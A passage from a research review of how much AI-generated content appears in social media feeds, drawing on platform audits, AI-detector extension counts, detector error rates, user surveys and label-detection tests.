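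*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit of a narrower category, from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen. The researchers used new accounts to collect posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. Fifteen of their 20 keywords concerned subjects where false content could do public harm, such as "flood", "war" and "trump". The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", referred to AI. After removing duplicates and posts that were too old, the researchers had 10,722 left.

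The researchers then classified a random sample of 500 posts by hand, with 100 risk-related posts and 25 AI-related posts from each platform. At least two researchers judged each post, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Among the 400 posts from risk-related searches, they found 43 deepfakes, or 11%. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share could be between about 8% and 14%.

The researchers define "deepfake" more broadly than in everyday use, following EU guidelines from July 2026. Their definition covers realistic images or video of anything that exists or plausibly could, if some viewers might take it for real. It includes an invented person walking down an ordinary street, but not a dragon. They judged each post as someone with poor digital skills might see it on a single viewing, which made them more likely to call it a deepfake. But they also required clear visual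 signs of AI or other manipulation. Five posts where they found no clear signs turned out to have AI labels, so they probably missed some convincing fakes.

Among the deepfakes in the full sample of 500 that had view counts, the median was 160,000 views and the mean was 8 million, so a few must have had far more views than the rest. But the searches favoured posts that the platforms were recommending, so a typical deepfake probably gets far fewer views than these did.

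Neither audit gives a rate for a whole platform. Stanusch and colleagues chose hashtags partly because AI-generated images of Trump and the pope had already gone viral, which would tend to raise the share of AI-generated content they found. Rijsbosch and colleagues deliberately looked for risky subjects and warn against treating their figures as platform-wide. To estimate a platform-wide rate from searches, a researcher would need to know how often people search for each term and also count what people see without searching. The drop from 24% to 11% does not show progress, because one audit counted any AI-generated visuals and the other counted only realistic ones that could deceive.

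The audits show that people who search for ordinary subjects, such as history or a current war, can come across AI-generated content without looking for it. This matters more if they are trying to find out what happened than if they are passing the time.

### How much AI-generated content carries a label

Counting labels would miss many AI-generated posts, because many don't have one. Of the 43 deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through risk-related searches, 14 (33%) carried a label from the platform or the creator. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Posts from AI-related searches carried labels more often, perhaps because creators who write "madewithai" in a caption are also more willing to disclose it officially.

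In the full set of posts from risk-related searches, 19% had an AI label on Instagram, 11% on TikTok, 5% on YouTube and 1% on X. These rates aren't a reliable way to compare how much AI-generated content the platforms have, because X doesn't require creators to label AI-generated posts and the platforms differ in what they detect. Newer posts were more likely to have labels, which could mean that AI-generated content is growing, that detection is improving, or both. YouTube's rate rose sharply for posts from the third quarter of 2026, soon after it introduced a new detection system in May.

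To test detection directly, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted them from an empty account on September 21, 2026, and checked them a day later.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
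| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

This test should have been easy, because 15 of the 17 files contained hidden markers identifying them as AI-generated and the researchers left them in. Slop makers who want to avoid a label can remove the markers, and platforms often remove them when they process an upload. An AI-generated video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may therefore be harder to detect.

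Detection still seems to be improving. In an earlier upload test by Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, YouTube labelled about half of the files, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found labels or other disclosures on about half of the AI-generated videos in their TikTok results, and creators had added all but one of the official labels. By August 2026, only about 40% of labels on Instagram and TikTok came from creators. On Instagram, though, 40% of labels were visible only to people who opened the post's description, so many viewers would miss them.

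### Pushing unwanted videos out of a feed

The TikTok experiments by Kaplan and colleagues on cooking, fitness and sports betting videos provide the best evidence on whether new users can get rid of slop once it fills their feeds.

The researchers ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones. After an account had developed an interest in a topic, they copied its viewing history to several new accounts by replaying the messages that the app had sent to TikTok's servers, so that accounts with the same history could then behave differently. For the next 200 videos, some accounts skipped everything and others pressed "Not Interested" on each video about the topic. For 200 more, half of the accounts went back to watching the topic while the rest carried on as before. The researchers did 15 runs, five for each of three topics.

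The button also worked better than skipping for topics other than cooking. It reduced the unwanted topic clearly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and there was no clear difference in the other five. When accounts started watching the topic again, it returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after using the button. Sports betting returned less often than cooking or fitness.

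So a determined user can probably push a topic out of a TikTok feed. Most people are less determined than these accounts, which rejected every relevant video. The button is also easy to overlook, because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to see it. But unlike the test accounts, real users can watch videos they like while rejecting others, which gives TikTok something to show instead.

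AI-generated content may be harder to remove from a feed than cooking videos, because someone who presses "Not Interested" on an AI-generated cat video might get fewer cats instead of less AI. In 2025, TikTok announced a separate control that lets users see more or less AI-generated content, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test it. The control can only work on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated. If it uses the same detection as TikTok's automatic labels, it could miss many AI-generated videos, since TikTok failed to label seven of the 17 files in the upload test.

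No published test appears to have tracked the share of AI-generated content in accounts as their feeds become personalised. Copied accounts would suit such a test. One could watch every AI-generated video to the end, another could skip them all, and a third could watch cooking videos regardless of how they were made. Recognising AI-generated videos quickly enough would be difficult. Kaplan and colleagues had ChatGPT decide whether a video was about cooking from its caption, hashtags and account profile, and its answers matched the majority view of four people 94% of the time. That approach would fail for much AI-generated content, because creators often don't mention AI. Only one of the 43 deepfakes from risk-related searches had a caption that did. The software would have to judge the video itself within a second or two, before the time spent on it started to change what TikTok showed next.

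## Records of what real users see in their feeds

Tests with new accounts measure what a platform shows new users. Finding out what established users see requires records from their own feeds. The largest such records on AI-generated content come from Pangram and GPTZero, two companies that sell AI detectors. Each offers a browser extension that checks the text of posts as a person scrolls and marks those it classifies as AI-generated. No published study seems to have measured how much AI-generated video real users see on TikTok, YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels or Facebook.

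### The Pangram and GPTZero counts

Pangram launched its extension on April 24, 2026, and collected results from users who agreed to share them. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers 1,002,627 posts and comments of more than 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Pangram classified 13.8% of them as AI-generated, and 25.7% of those longer than 250 words.

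GPTZero's *Scrolling through ghosts* (2026) draws on a much larger set of 43 million distinct posts that its users scrolled past between February 23 and October 31, 2026. GPTZero flagged about 18% of posts across five social networks from July to October. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* gives Pangram's rates by post length, and Antipov (2026), in *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты*, adds GPTZero's rates for Medium and Substack.

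| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| Facebook | not covered | not covered | 25% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | 16% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | not covered | not covered | about 5% |

The companies used different software and had different users, but both found the most AI-generated text on LinkedIn and very little on Reddit. LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the items Pangram checked and 62% of those it flagged. Given the overall rate of 13.8%, about 26% of the LinkedIn items were AI-generated. That is lower than either of Pangram's LinkedIn figures in the table, perhaps because the table leaves out comments. Spero thinks people are more willing to have AI write for them in professional settings, even under their real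 names, than on casual or anonymous platforms. LinkedIn also encouraged the use of AI for years with a "Write with AI" button.

Reddit's low rate comes mostly from its comments, which made up 72% of the Reddit items. Pangram classified 98.1% of the comments as human-written. Among the posts that start discussions, 11.6% were AI-generated, compared with 10.0% on X. People who read only the posts are therefore likely to see a larger share of AI-generated text than people who read the discussions.

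Longer posts are more likely to be flagged as AI-generated, up to a point. GPTZero flagged 5% of posts of up to 300 characters, 28% of those between 600 and 1,000, and 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000, but only 26% of those over 5,000. 404 Media suggests that the rate is low for short posts because people rarely bother to have AI write a few words. Detectors may also miss more AI-generated posts when they are short, because there is less text to analyze. Among reviews of 1,000 to 2,000 characters, GPTZero flagged 35% on Google Maps and 25% on Amazon.

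The growth of this share is harder to measure. *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a rise from about 10% of posts in February to 19% in July, but the February figure covers LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the July figure also includes Facebook and YouTube. The comparison is fairer for LinkedIn alone, where the rate rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), though GPTZero's mix of users may also have changed over those months.

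The overall share then stayed at 18% to 19% until the end of October. GPTZero attributes this to platforms' measures against AI-generated content. That could be right, but LinkedIn's rate was much higher in July than in March, even though it announced measures in May.

### Who installs a detector and what it counts

People who install an AI detector may have either more or less AI-generated text in their feeds than other people. Spero told 404 Media that Pangram's figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI-generated text. Bloomberg describes a GPTZero user, a software engineer in Manchester, who won't open the posts the detector flags. LinkedIn may show him fewer of these posts if it treats not opening them as a sign of disinterest. But people may also install a detector because their feeds are already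 full of AI-generated posts, in which case the figures would overstate how much other people see.

The extensions also miss a lot of what their own users see. They run in a web browser, so they don't record what people see in phone apps. GPTZero requires users to log in and limits those on its free plan to 100 checks an hour, so it records only part of their longest scrolling sessions. Both companies also profit from concern about AI-generated text. Their counts may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them because the posts come from private feeds.

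Recruiting people who didn't set out to find a detector would give a more representative sample. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on reducing political hostility by reordering feeds, shows this is possible on a large scale. Its researchers recruited users of Facebook, X and Reddit through survey panels and market research companies, and 17,095 people installed their extension. But only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and the study accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer.

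Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector* is an extension for a similar study of AI-generated text. Invited participants let Pangram's software check their X and LinkedIn feeds. The study doesn't seem to have any published results yet. The extension shows participants a badge with the verdict on each post, which could affect what they read and therefore what the platforms show them next.

Another problem is that Pangram and GPTZero count each post once, however many of their users see it. Antipov reports that GPTZero's extension made almost 69 million checks on the 43 million posts, or about 1.6 per post. If 18% of the posts were AI-generated, they could account for anywhere from 11% of the checks (if each was checked only once) to 49% (if all the repeat checks were of AI-generated posts). The true share is probably not close to either extreme, but GPTZero's published rates don't narrow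 the range. The company could narrow it by publishing the share of checks that led to a flag.

Leaving out short posts also makes the rates higher than the AI-generated share of a whole feed. Many posts on X are shorter than Pangram's 50-word minimum. If 60% of the posts in someone's X feed were that short and none were AI-generated, Pangram's rate of 10% would fall to 4% of the whole feed. AI-generated posts could take up a larger share of reading time, since they tend to be long, or a smaller share if people give up on them after a sentence.

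GPTZero's overall figure of 18% equals the unweighted average of the rates for the five platforms. If GPTZero calculated it that way, LinkedIn counts as much as Facebook, which far more people use. For someone who never uses LinkedIn, the rates for the platforms they do use are more informative.

### How detector errors affect the results

An AI detector can miss AI-generated text, and it can wrongly flag human writing. The share of human-written items that it flags is its false-positive rate. Even a low rate can distort the results when most of the posts are human-written. The share of posts that a detector flags is

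$$\text{share flagged} = p \times d + (1 - p) \times f$$

where *p* is the true share of AI-generated posts, *d* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is its false-positive rate.

Suppose that 3% of 10,000 posts are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of human-written posts. It correctly flags 270 of the 300 AI-generated posts and wrongly flags 194 of the 9,700 human-written ones. About 42% of its 464 flags are therefore wrong. Using the flagged share, 4.6%, as an estimate of how many posts are AI-generated would overstate the true share by about half.

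The same formula can be used to estimate the true share of AI-generated posts from the flagged share. The table shows these estimates for Reddit, where GPTZero flagged 5% of posts, and LinkedIn, where it flagged 42%, again assuming that the detector catches 90% of AI-generated posts.

| False-positive rate | Reddit: true share | Reddit: flags that are wrong | LinkedIn: true share | LinkedIn: flags that are wrong |
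|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 39% | 45% | 2.6% |

Wrongly flagged human posts can't explain the high figure for LinkedIn, because the estimated true share hardly changes with the false-positive rate. The estimates for Reddit and YouTube depend heavily on that rate.

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written texts as AI-generated (0.01%). GPTZero claims a false positive rate of less than 0.03% for its latest model, and 0.002% for texts over 300 words, although another of its pages says only "under 1%".

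Independent tests mostly support low false-positive rates, but they can't confirm rates as low as these. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tried both detectors on 200 human-written texts, including 50 Reddit posts, and neither detector labeled any of them as AI-generated. However, a detector with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5% could plausibly make no mistakes on a sample of that size.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports a larger test on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and AI-generated versions of them. Pangram's false-positive rate ranged from zero to 0.75% across the six types of text, and GPTZero's from zero to 2.4%. GPTZero did worst on Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words and are probably the closest of the six types to social media posts. Pangram missed at most 2% of AI-generated passages of any type, and GPTZero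 at most 7%.

Those results may overstate the detectors' accuracy. A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI-generated. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best for each type of text, using the same passages on which they tested the detectors. For Amazon reviews, GPTZero's cut-off was 0.875 out of 1. If GPTZero's extension flags posts at lower scores, it could wrongly flag more human-written posts than the test suggests. However, both companies have since released new models.

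Social media posts could also be harder to classify than the texts in most tests. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran detectors from academic research on Reddit and YouTube comments from 2019, when almost nobody could have been posting AI-generated text. The detectors flagged between 9% and 73% of the comments as AI-generated. The researchers had set one detector, RAIDAR, to a 1% false-positive rate on its original test data, but it flagged 9% to 18% of the comments in their main samples. They didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, which usually beat academic detectors in comparisons. Running those two on LinkedIn and Reddit posts from 2019 would be a simple check of the companies' claims.

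Sun et al. (2025), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran their detector on posts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the early results give a rough measure of how often it flags human writing by mistake. On Reddit, it flagged 1.3% of posts in January 2022 and 2.5% in October 2024. Most of the January 2022 flags were probably mistakes, so about half of the October 2024 flags could be too. On Medium, the share rose from 1.8% to 37%, far more than mistakes could explain.

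### Posts that people write and AI edits

For LinkedIn, a more important uncertainty is what counts as AI-generated, because many people write a post themselves and then ask a chatbot to tidy it up. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts edited in a similar way. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But after AI had lightly edited human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%.

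If the detectors treat LinkedIn posts the same way, their figures include many posts for which a person supplied the ideas and most of the wording. Readers tired of the style might object to those posts too, but they aren't AI-generated in the sense that AI made most of the content, and they are even less likely to be slop, which people produce in bulk.

GPTZero and Pangram both have a "mixed" label for partly AI-written text, but it seems less reliable than their "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on university application essays written before ChatGPT, and very few got the "AI" label. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts. Pangram's was also much higher when "mixed" labels were included. This affects Pangram's finding that nearly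 half of the long articles on X contained AI writing, because it labelled 23.9% of them as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as mixed.

The choice of detector can also shift the results by several points. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, of which Pangram had labelled 500 as AI-generated and 500 as human-written. GPTZero flagged only 40% of the articles, even with "mixed" counted as AI. It classified 108 of the first group as human-written and flagged ten of the second.

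A third company, Originality.ai, found far more AI-generated text on LinkedIn than either Pangram or GPTZero. It classified 81.2% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as likely AI, according to AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026). The posts covered nine topics, and each was at least 100 words long. GPTZero's rate for LinkedIn that month was 42%. Originality.ai's false-positive rate was at most about 2% in Jabarian and Imas's test, so mistakes with purely human writing are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The choice of posts and how each detector handles AI-edited text probably matter more. Originality.ai also sampled published posts, some of which may have had hardly any readers.

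### Why most users can see slop without seeing much of it

Even a small share of AI-generated content is enough to reach almost everyone. If a share *p* of the items in a feed is AI-generated and each item is an independent draw, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* items is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of items are AI-generated, a person who views 100 items has a 63% chance of seeing at least one AI-generated item. If 5% are, the chance is over 99%.

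Regular TikTok users can see 100 videos in a day. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos more efficiently, 100 users shared their viewing histories for $15 each. The median history contained 46,600 different videos, and the histories covered between 170 and 450 days, or roughly 100 to 270 videos a day. At 100 a day, if one video in a thousand were AI-generated, half of users would see at least one within a week and 95% within a month. The average user would see about three in that month. A claim that "almost everyone" has seen AI slop could therefore be true whether it makes up a tiny share of feeds or a large one.

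The formula assumes that everyone has the same share of AI-generated content in their feed. But recommendation feeds show people more of what they watch, so some users probably get much more than others. This unevenness lowers reach for a given average share, because each user counts toward reach only once, however many AI-generated videos they see.

Suppose that AI-generated content makes up an average of 1% of the items users view, but that the share is 9.1% for a tenth of users and 0.1% for everyone else. If all users view the same number of items, that tenth accounts for 91% of all views of AI-generated content. The table compares reach in this case with reach when everyone has the same share.

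| Items viewed per person | Reach if everyone has a 1% share | Reach if a tenth of users get most of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The difference is large after one day and has almost disappeared after a month. By then, nearly everyone in the uneven group has seen something AI-generated, but nine in ten have seen only about three such items out of 3,000, while the rest have seen more than 270. A survey asking whether people had seen any AI-generated content in the past month would barely distinguish the users who saw a little from those who saw a lot.

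AI-generated content could also arrive in bursts. For example, watching one video of a talking cat to the end might bring several more. Bursts would lower the chance of seeing any in a short session, even if AI-generated content made up the same share of a person's feed over the month.

It is unknown how concentrated exposure is among users. Pangram and GPTZero could work this out because their extensions check posts for individual users, but the rates they publish combine all users. A rate of 42% on LinkedIn could mean that about two-fifths of nearly every user's feed is AI-generated, or that some users see very little AI-generated content and others see almost nothing else. Publishing the shares for the median user and the most exposed tenth of users would show which is closer to the truth.

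### The missing evidence on video

Much of the concern about slop is about video, but the extension data provide little information about it. GPTZero says its tool scans the text in a feed, so its figures of 5% for YouTube and 25% for Facebook are not estimates of how many videos or pictures are AI-generated. For example, an AI-generated image of Jesus with a one-word caption has too little text for the tool to classify. GPTZero says it plans to add platforms including TikTok and Instagram, but checking captions there would still leave out the videos themselves.

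At the viewing rates in the *SILC* study, a user would see one to three AI-generated videos a day if they made up 1% of the feed. At 59%, the share Kapwing found on one new TikTok account, the user would see about 60 to 160 a day. Regular users' feeds probably contain a smaller share than that account's, but no published measurement shows how much smaller.

*SILC* didn't check which videos were AI-generated, but the same kind of data would suit a study that did. TikTok lets users download a list of the videos they have seen, including when and for how long they watched each one. Researchers could use these lists to calculate AI-generated videos' share of both videos seen and viewing time, and to see how much users differ.

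Researchers using viewing histories to measure how much slop people see would have to look up the videos soon after they were watched. The 100 TikTok histories contained 3.9 million different videos, but the researchers could get details for only 2.65 million, partly because some had been deleted or had become inaccessible. If slop disappears from TikTok more often than other videos do, a study of old viewing histories would underestimate how much of it people saw.

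Detection errors would be a problem here too. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a video detector could wrongly flag more than 900 of the 46,600 videos in the median history. Researchers could instead check a random sample by hand. If 5% of the videos in a user's history were AI-generated, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points, provided the checkers could recognise AI-generated video.

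Users could also label the videos in their feeds themselves. In *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 people mark which videos from their own TikTok feeds they considered political. The same method would identify AI-generated videos that viewers recognise, but it would miss any they took for real.

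## What people report seeing and how they respond to it

Surveys can reach people who would never install an AI detector, and they can cover video as well as text. They provide good evidence that many people distrust AI-generated content and want to know when they are looking at it. But they are a poor measure of how much of it people see, and they can't show whether it harms them.

### How often people think they see it

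In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 US adults, "How often do you see AI on social media?" Twenty percent answered "always", 36% "often" and 25% "sometimes", while 16% said never or almost never (*Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes*, 2026).

Half of social media users in the UK believe they see a deepfake video at least once a day, according to the consumer organisation Which?. It estimates that this is 26 million adults. In an earlier survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake in the previous six months, the online safety charity SWGfL reports. Realistic AI video has become easier to make since then, but people may also have started calling more things deepfakes.

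Fewer people report often seeing undisclosed AI in the news. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. About 15% of respondents said they always or often come across an unlabelled news story that they suspect AI wrote at least partly. The figure was 30% in Argentina, 17% in the US and around 10% in the other countries.

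None of these answers can be turned into an exposure share. "Often" has no fixed meaning, so two people who each see two AI-generated videos a day could give different answers. "AI on social media" could also include the chatbots built into apps, or human-written posts about AI.

People also misjudge what they have seen. In the Reuters Institute survey, 29% of French respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer to an online search in the past week. Yet as far as the researchers knew, Google, which has about 89% of the French search market, had not launched its AI answers there. Some respondents may have used Bing or been thinking of a chatbot, but others probably mistook ordinary search results for AI answers.

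People can miss convincing fakes and can also suspect that real footage is fake. Suppose two people each watch 100 videos. The first sees 20 AI-generated videos, recognises a quarter of them and never suspects a real one. The second sees only one AI-generated video but wrongly suspects 5% of the real ones. Both will think they saw about five AI-generated videos, although the first saw 20 times as many as the second.

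Memory adds a further error, because people are more likely to remember a video that annoyed them than one they half-watched. These errors bias the estimates in different directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The measured rates don't settle this either, because GPTZero, which flagged 18% of posts as AI-generated, checked only text.

### Confidence and ability

Surveys differ widely on how many US adults trust themselves to recognise AI-generated content. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025) covered content in general, while its *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* (2025) covered only video.

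| Survey | Sample | Asked about | More than "somewhat" confident | At least "somewhat" confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Pictures, videos and text | 12% | up to 47% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 | Text, images or video | 16% | 57% |
| Verasight, November 2025 | 1,000 | Video | 45% | 71% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the response options. In November, Verasight used a five-point scale: "not confident at all", "slightly", "somewhat", "fairly" and "completely". The "seven in ten" in the headline includes everyone who chose the midpoint, "somewhat". If "somewhat" doesn't count as confident, a majority lacked confidence in all three surveys. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a CNET survey with a similar result, in which 44% of US adults who use social media were confident they could tell real content from content that AI had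 created or altered.

In Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 52% of UK teenagers said they were confident they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those teenagers failed to identify an AI-generated image. The test used only one image, and without the score of the teenagers who weren't confident, it doesn't show whether confidence was related to ability.

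In May 2026, Which? tested whether people could tell two deepfake videos from two real ones. It showed a random three of the four to each of 514 people, a representative sample of UK adults. It reported that 70% made at least one mistake, compared with the 87.5% expected from random guessing. The full results (30% got all three right, 41% two, 21% one and 8% none) work out at about 64% of judgements correct, compared with 50% for guessing, so people could tell the videos apart to some extent, but not reliably.

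A third test, reported by IT Brief UK, had worse results. UK adults correctly identified 53% of AI-generated still photographs, 41% of face-swaps and 27% of AI-generated videos. If the only choices were "real" and "AI-generated", guessing would score about 50%, so the result for videos would suggest that people tend to assume a video is real unless something looks wrong. If people could also answer "not sure", the 27% is less surprising.

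The same test gives the clearest evidence that confidence can be misplaced. Among people who had made AI images or videos themselves, 63% were confident, compared with 32% of those who hadn't, yet their scores were no better. People who said they regularly checked suspicious content against another source did no better either. (That habit could still protect them in real life, where they can look things up.)

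Results like these go out of date quickly because video generators keep improving. They also come from people who knew they were taking a test. Someone scrolling through a feed isn't usually looking for fakes and probably misses more of them.

### Distrust, worry and the demand for labels

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection* treats this as support for labels, though that isn't quite what Pew asked. Surveys that did ask about disclosure found even more support. According to IBC, Ofcom found that 85% of adults want online platforms to label AI content. *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds* (Angelo, 2026) covers a survey that the media intelligence company Meltwater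 and YouGov ran in February and March 2026, in which 86% of 9,869 adults in seven countries thought brands should disclose their use of generative AI.

Respondents can easily agree with a question like this because a label requires nothing of them. Their answers don't show how much they would give up for labels, or whether they would pay attention to them. Only 34% of the adults in Ofcom's research had ever seen a label. In the CNET survey, 30% of US social media users said they look for labels when checking whether an image or video is real.

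It is harder to tell how worried people are about slop, because most of the survey questions are about generative AI as a whole. In the Meltwater survey, 39% said they were excited about a future with more generative AI and 51% disagreed, the Daily Tribune (2026) reports. People could disagree because of slop, but also because they are worried about their jobs or electricity bills.

Communication researchers have long found that people tend to think media affects others more than themselves, a pattern known as the third-person effect. If that applies to AI-generated content, a survey could find widespread alarm about it even when hardly anyone feels affected.

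The Reuters Institute asked people in six countries whether generative AI would make their own lives, and society, better or worse. Optimists outnumbered pessimists about their own lives in four countries. Pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists about society in three, including the US, where the share expecting generative AI to make society worse had risen by seven percentage points in a year. This is the closest evidence available, as no representative survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the same people both questions about AI-generated posts specifically.

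The gap fits the third-person effect, but it could also be a reasonable judgement. A person may find ChatGPT useful and still think AI will damage elections or put other people out of work. Respondents in the same survey were relatively hopeful about social media. They thought social media companies were among the heaviest users of generative AI, and many expected this to improve their own experience. The survey took place in mid-2025, before much of the growth in AI-generated video, so opinion may have changed.

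### Entertainment and information

Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University, argues that whether AI-generated content bothers people depends on why they are on the platform. She told the BBC that someone who opens a short-video app purely for fun has one standard: "is it entertaining?" (Maxwell School, *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’*, 2026). Someone who wants to learn about a topic or connect with a community may find AI-generated content more of a problem.

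Survey answers mostly support her. In *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people to imagine enjoying or learning from something and then finding out that AI was involved.

| What they had liked | Would like it less | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A song | 38% | 58% |
| A painting | 49% | 48% |
| A news article | 56% | 36% |
| A political candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |

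The last question was whether people would think less of the candidate, so it also measures whether they consider such help dishonest. In the Meltwater survey, 53% accepted AI-generated content in entertainment and 47% in advertising, but far fewer accepted it in news. In the Reuters Institute survey, only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist.

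Teenagers may be less strict. Ofcom found that 40% of UK users of AI aged 13 to 17 would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one by a human, while 43% would trust it less. Young adults are more critical of AI-generated art than older people are. In Pew's survey, 53% of Americans under 30 would like a song less if AI had written it, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults hold this view even though they use generative AI more. In the Reuters Institute's six countries, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used it in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over.

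Thorson's distinction is harder to apply to a recommendation feed than to a single video, since a person who opens TikTok to relax can be shown a health video a minute later. In its count of TikTok hashtags, Kapwing found far more slop in health, history and science than in music and fashion, which suggests that slop is common in some of the subjects where people have most reason to object to it. Surveys don't measure whether people notice that they have moved from entertainment to information.

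### What people do about it

LinkedIn offers the best figures on how users respond to slop. In July 2026, it announced a "seems like AI slop" button for reporting posts, and more than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). That is only about 0.08% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, but many of those rarely log in and others may not have noticed the button.

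The clicks record users' suspicions, some of which will be wrong. Someone with a stiff writing style, for example, could be reported for work they wrote themselves.

LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, also said that views of what the company classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40% in a few weeks. Without a starting level, we can't tell whether slop fell from, for example, 10% of views to 6% or from 1% to 0.6%. It is also unclear how much the button contributed, because LinkedIn was taking other measures at the time. GPTZero still flagged 42% of LinkedIn posts from mid-July onwards, but that figure covers posts rather than views and includes AI-written posts that LinkedIn wouldn't call slop.

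TikTok and Pinterest both have settings for seeing less AI-generated content, but neither company seems to have published how many people use them. Low use wouldn't prove that people are satisfied, since many never look through an app's settings.

Many people say they want help identifying AI-generated content, but few report using detection tools. In a survey by Pangram, 75% of online users were interested in a tool that would alert them to AI-generated content. Pangram sells such a tool, so it had a commercial interest in the result. In the CNET survey, only 5% of US social media users said they use deepfake detection tools to check images or videos. A quarter said they do nothing to check, while 60% said they look for visual clues such as distorted hands or odd shadows, which become less useful as the technology improves.

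People may also judge AI-generated video differently when they are the ones making it. YouTube commissioned a survey of nearly 700 people in the US aged 14 to 44 who had posted a video in the past year. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* that 61% were interested in using AI to put themselves into videos. A dislike of slop doesn't extend to every use of AI, although YouTube promotes tools for doing this, and people who post videos aren't typical of those who only watch.

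Slop channels collect billions of views, which seems to conflict with surveys in which many people say they dislike AI-generated content. One explanation is that the viewers and the critics are different people. In Pew's survey, 58% said that learning a song was AI-generated wouldn't change their opinion of it, while 38% said they would like it less. The first group could supply an enormous audience while the second complained. Angry comments are a poor guide to which group is bigger, because many users don't actively post. In Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), a survey of 7,533 UK adults, only 49% of social media users said they actively post, share or comment.

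Another explanation is that many viewers don't realise that AI made what they are watching, so we can't tell from their viewing whether they would mind if they knew. Some of the views also come from people who scrolled straight past. Some people probably watch things they dislike, out of curiosity or irritation.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people what they think of AI-generated video and then, with their permission, checking their viewing histories. For people who say they dislike it, researchers would need to compare how long they watch AI-generated and human-made videos, and ask which ones they had recognised as AI. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

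## Experiments on how AI-generated posts and videos affect viewers

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether people dislike AI-generated content itself or only the idea of it, because researchers control both what participants see and what they are told about its origin. Most of the experiments so far took less than an hour, so they measure first reactions, which may fade or grow over months of watching. Many also used images or clips more polished than typical slop.

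### Engagement and enjoyment

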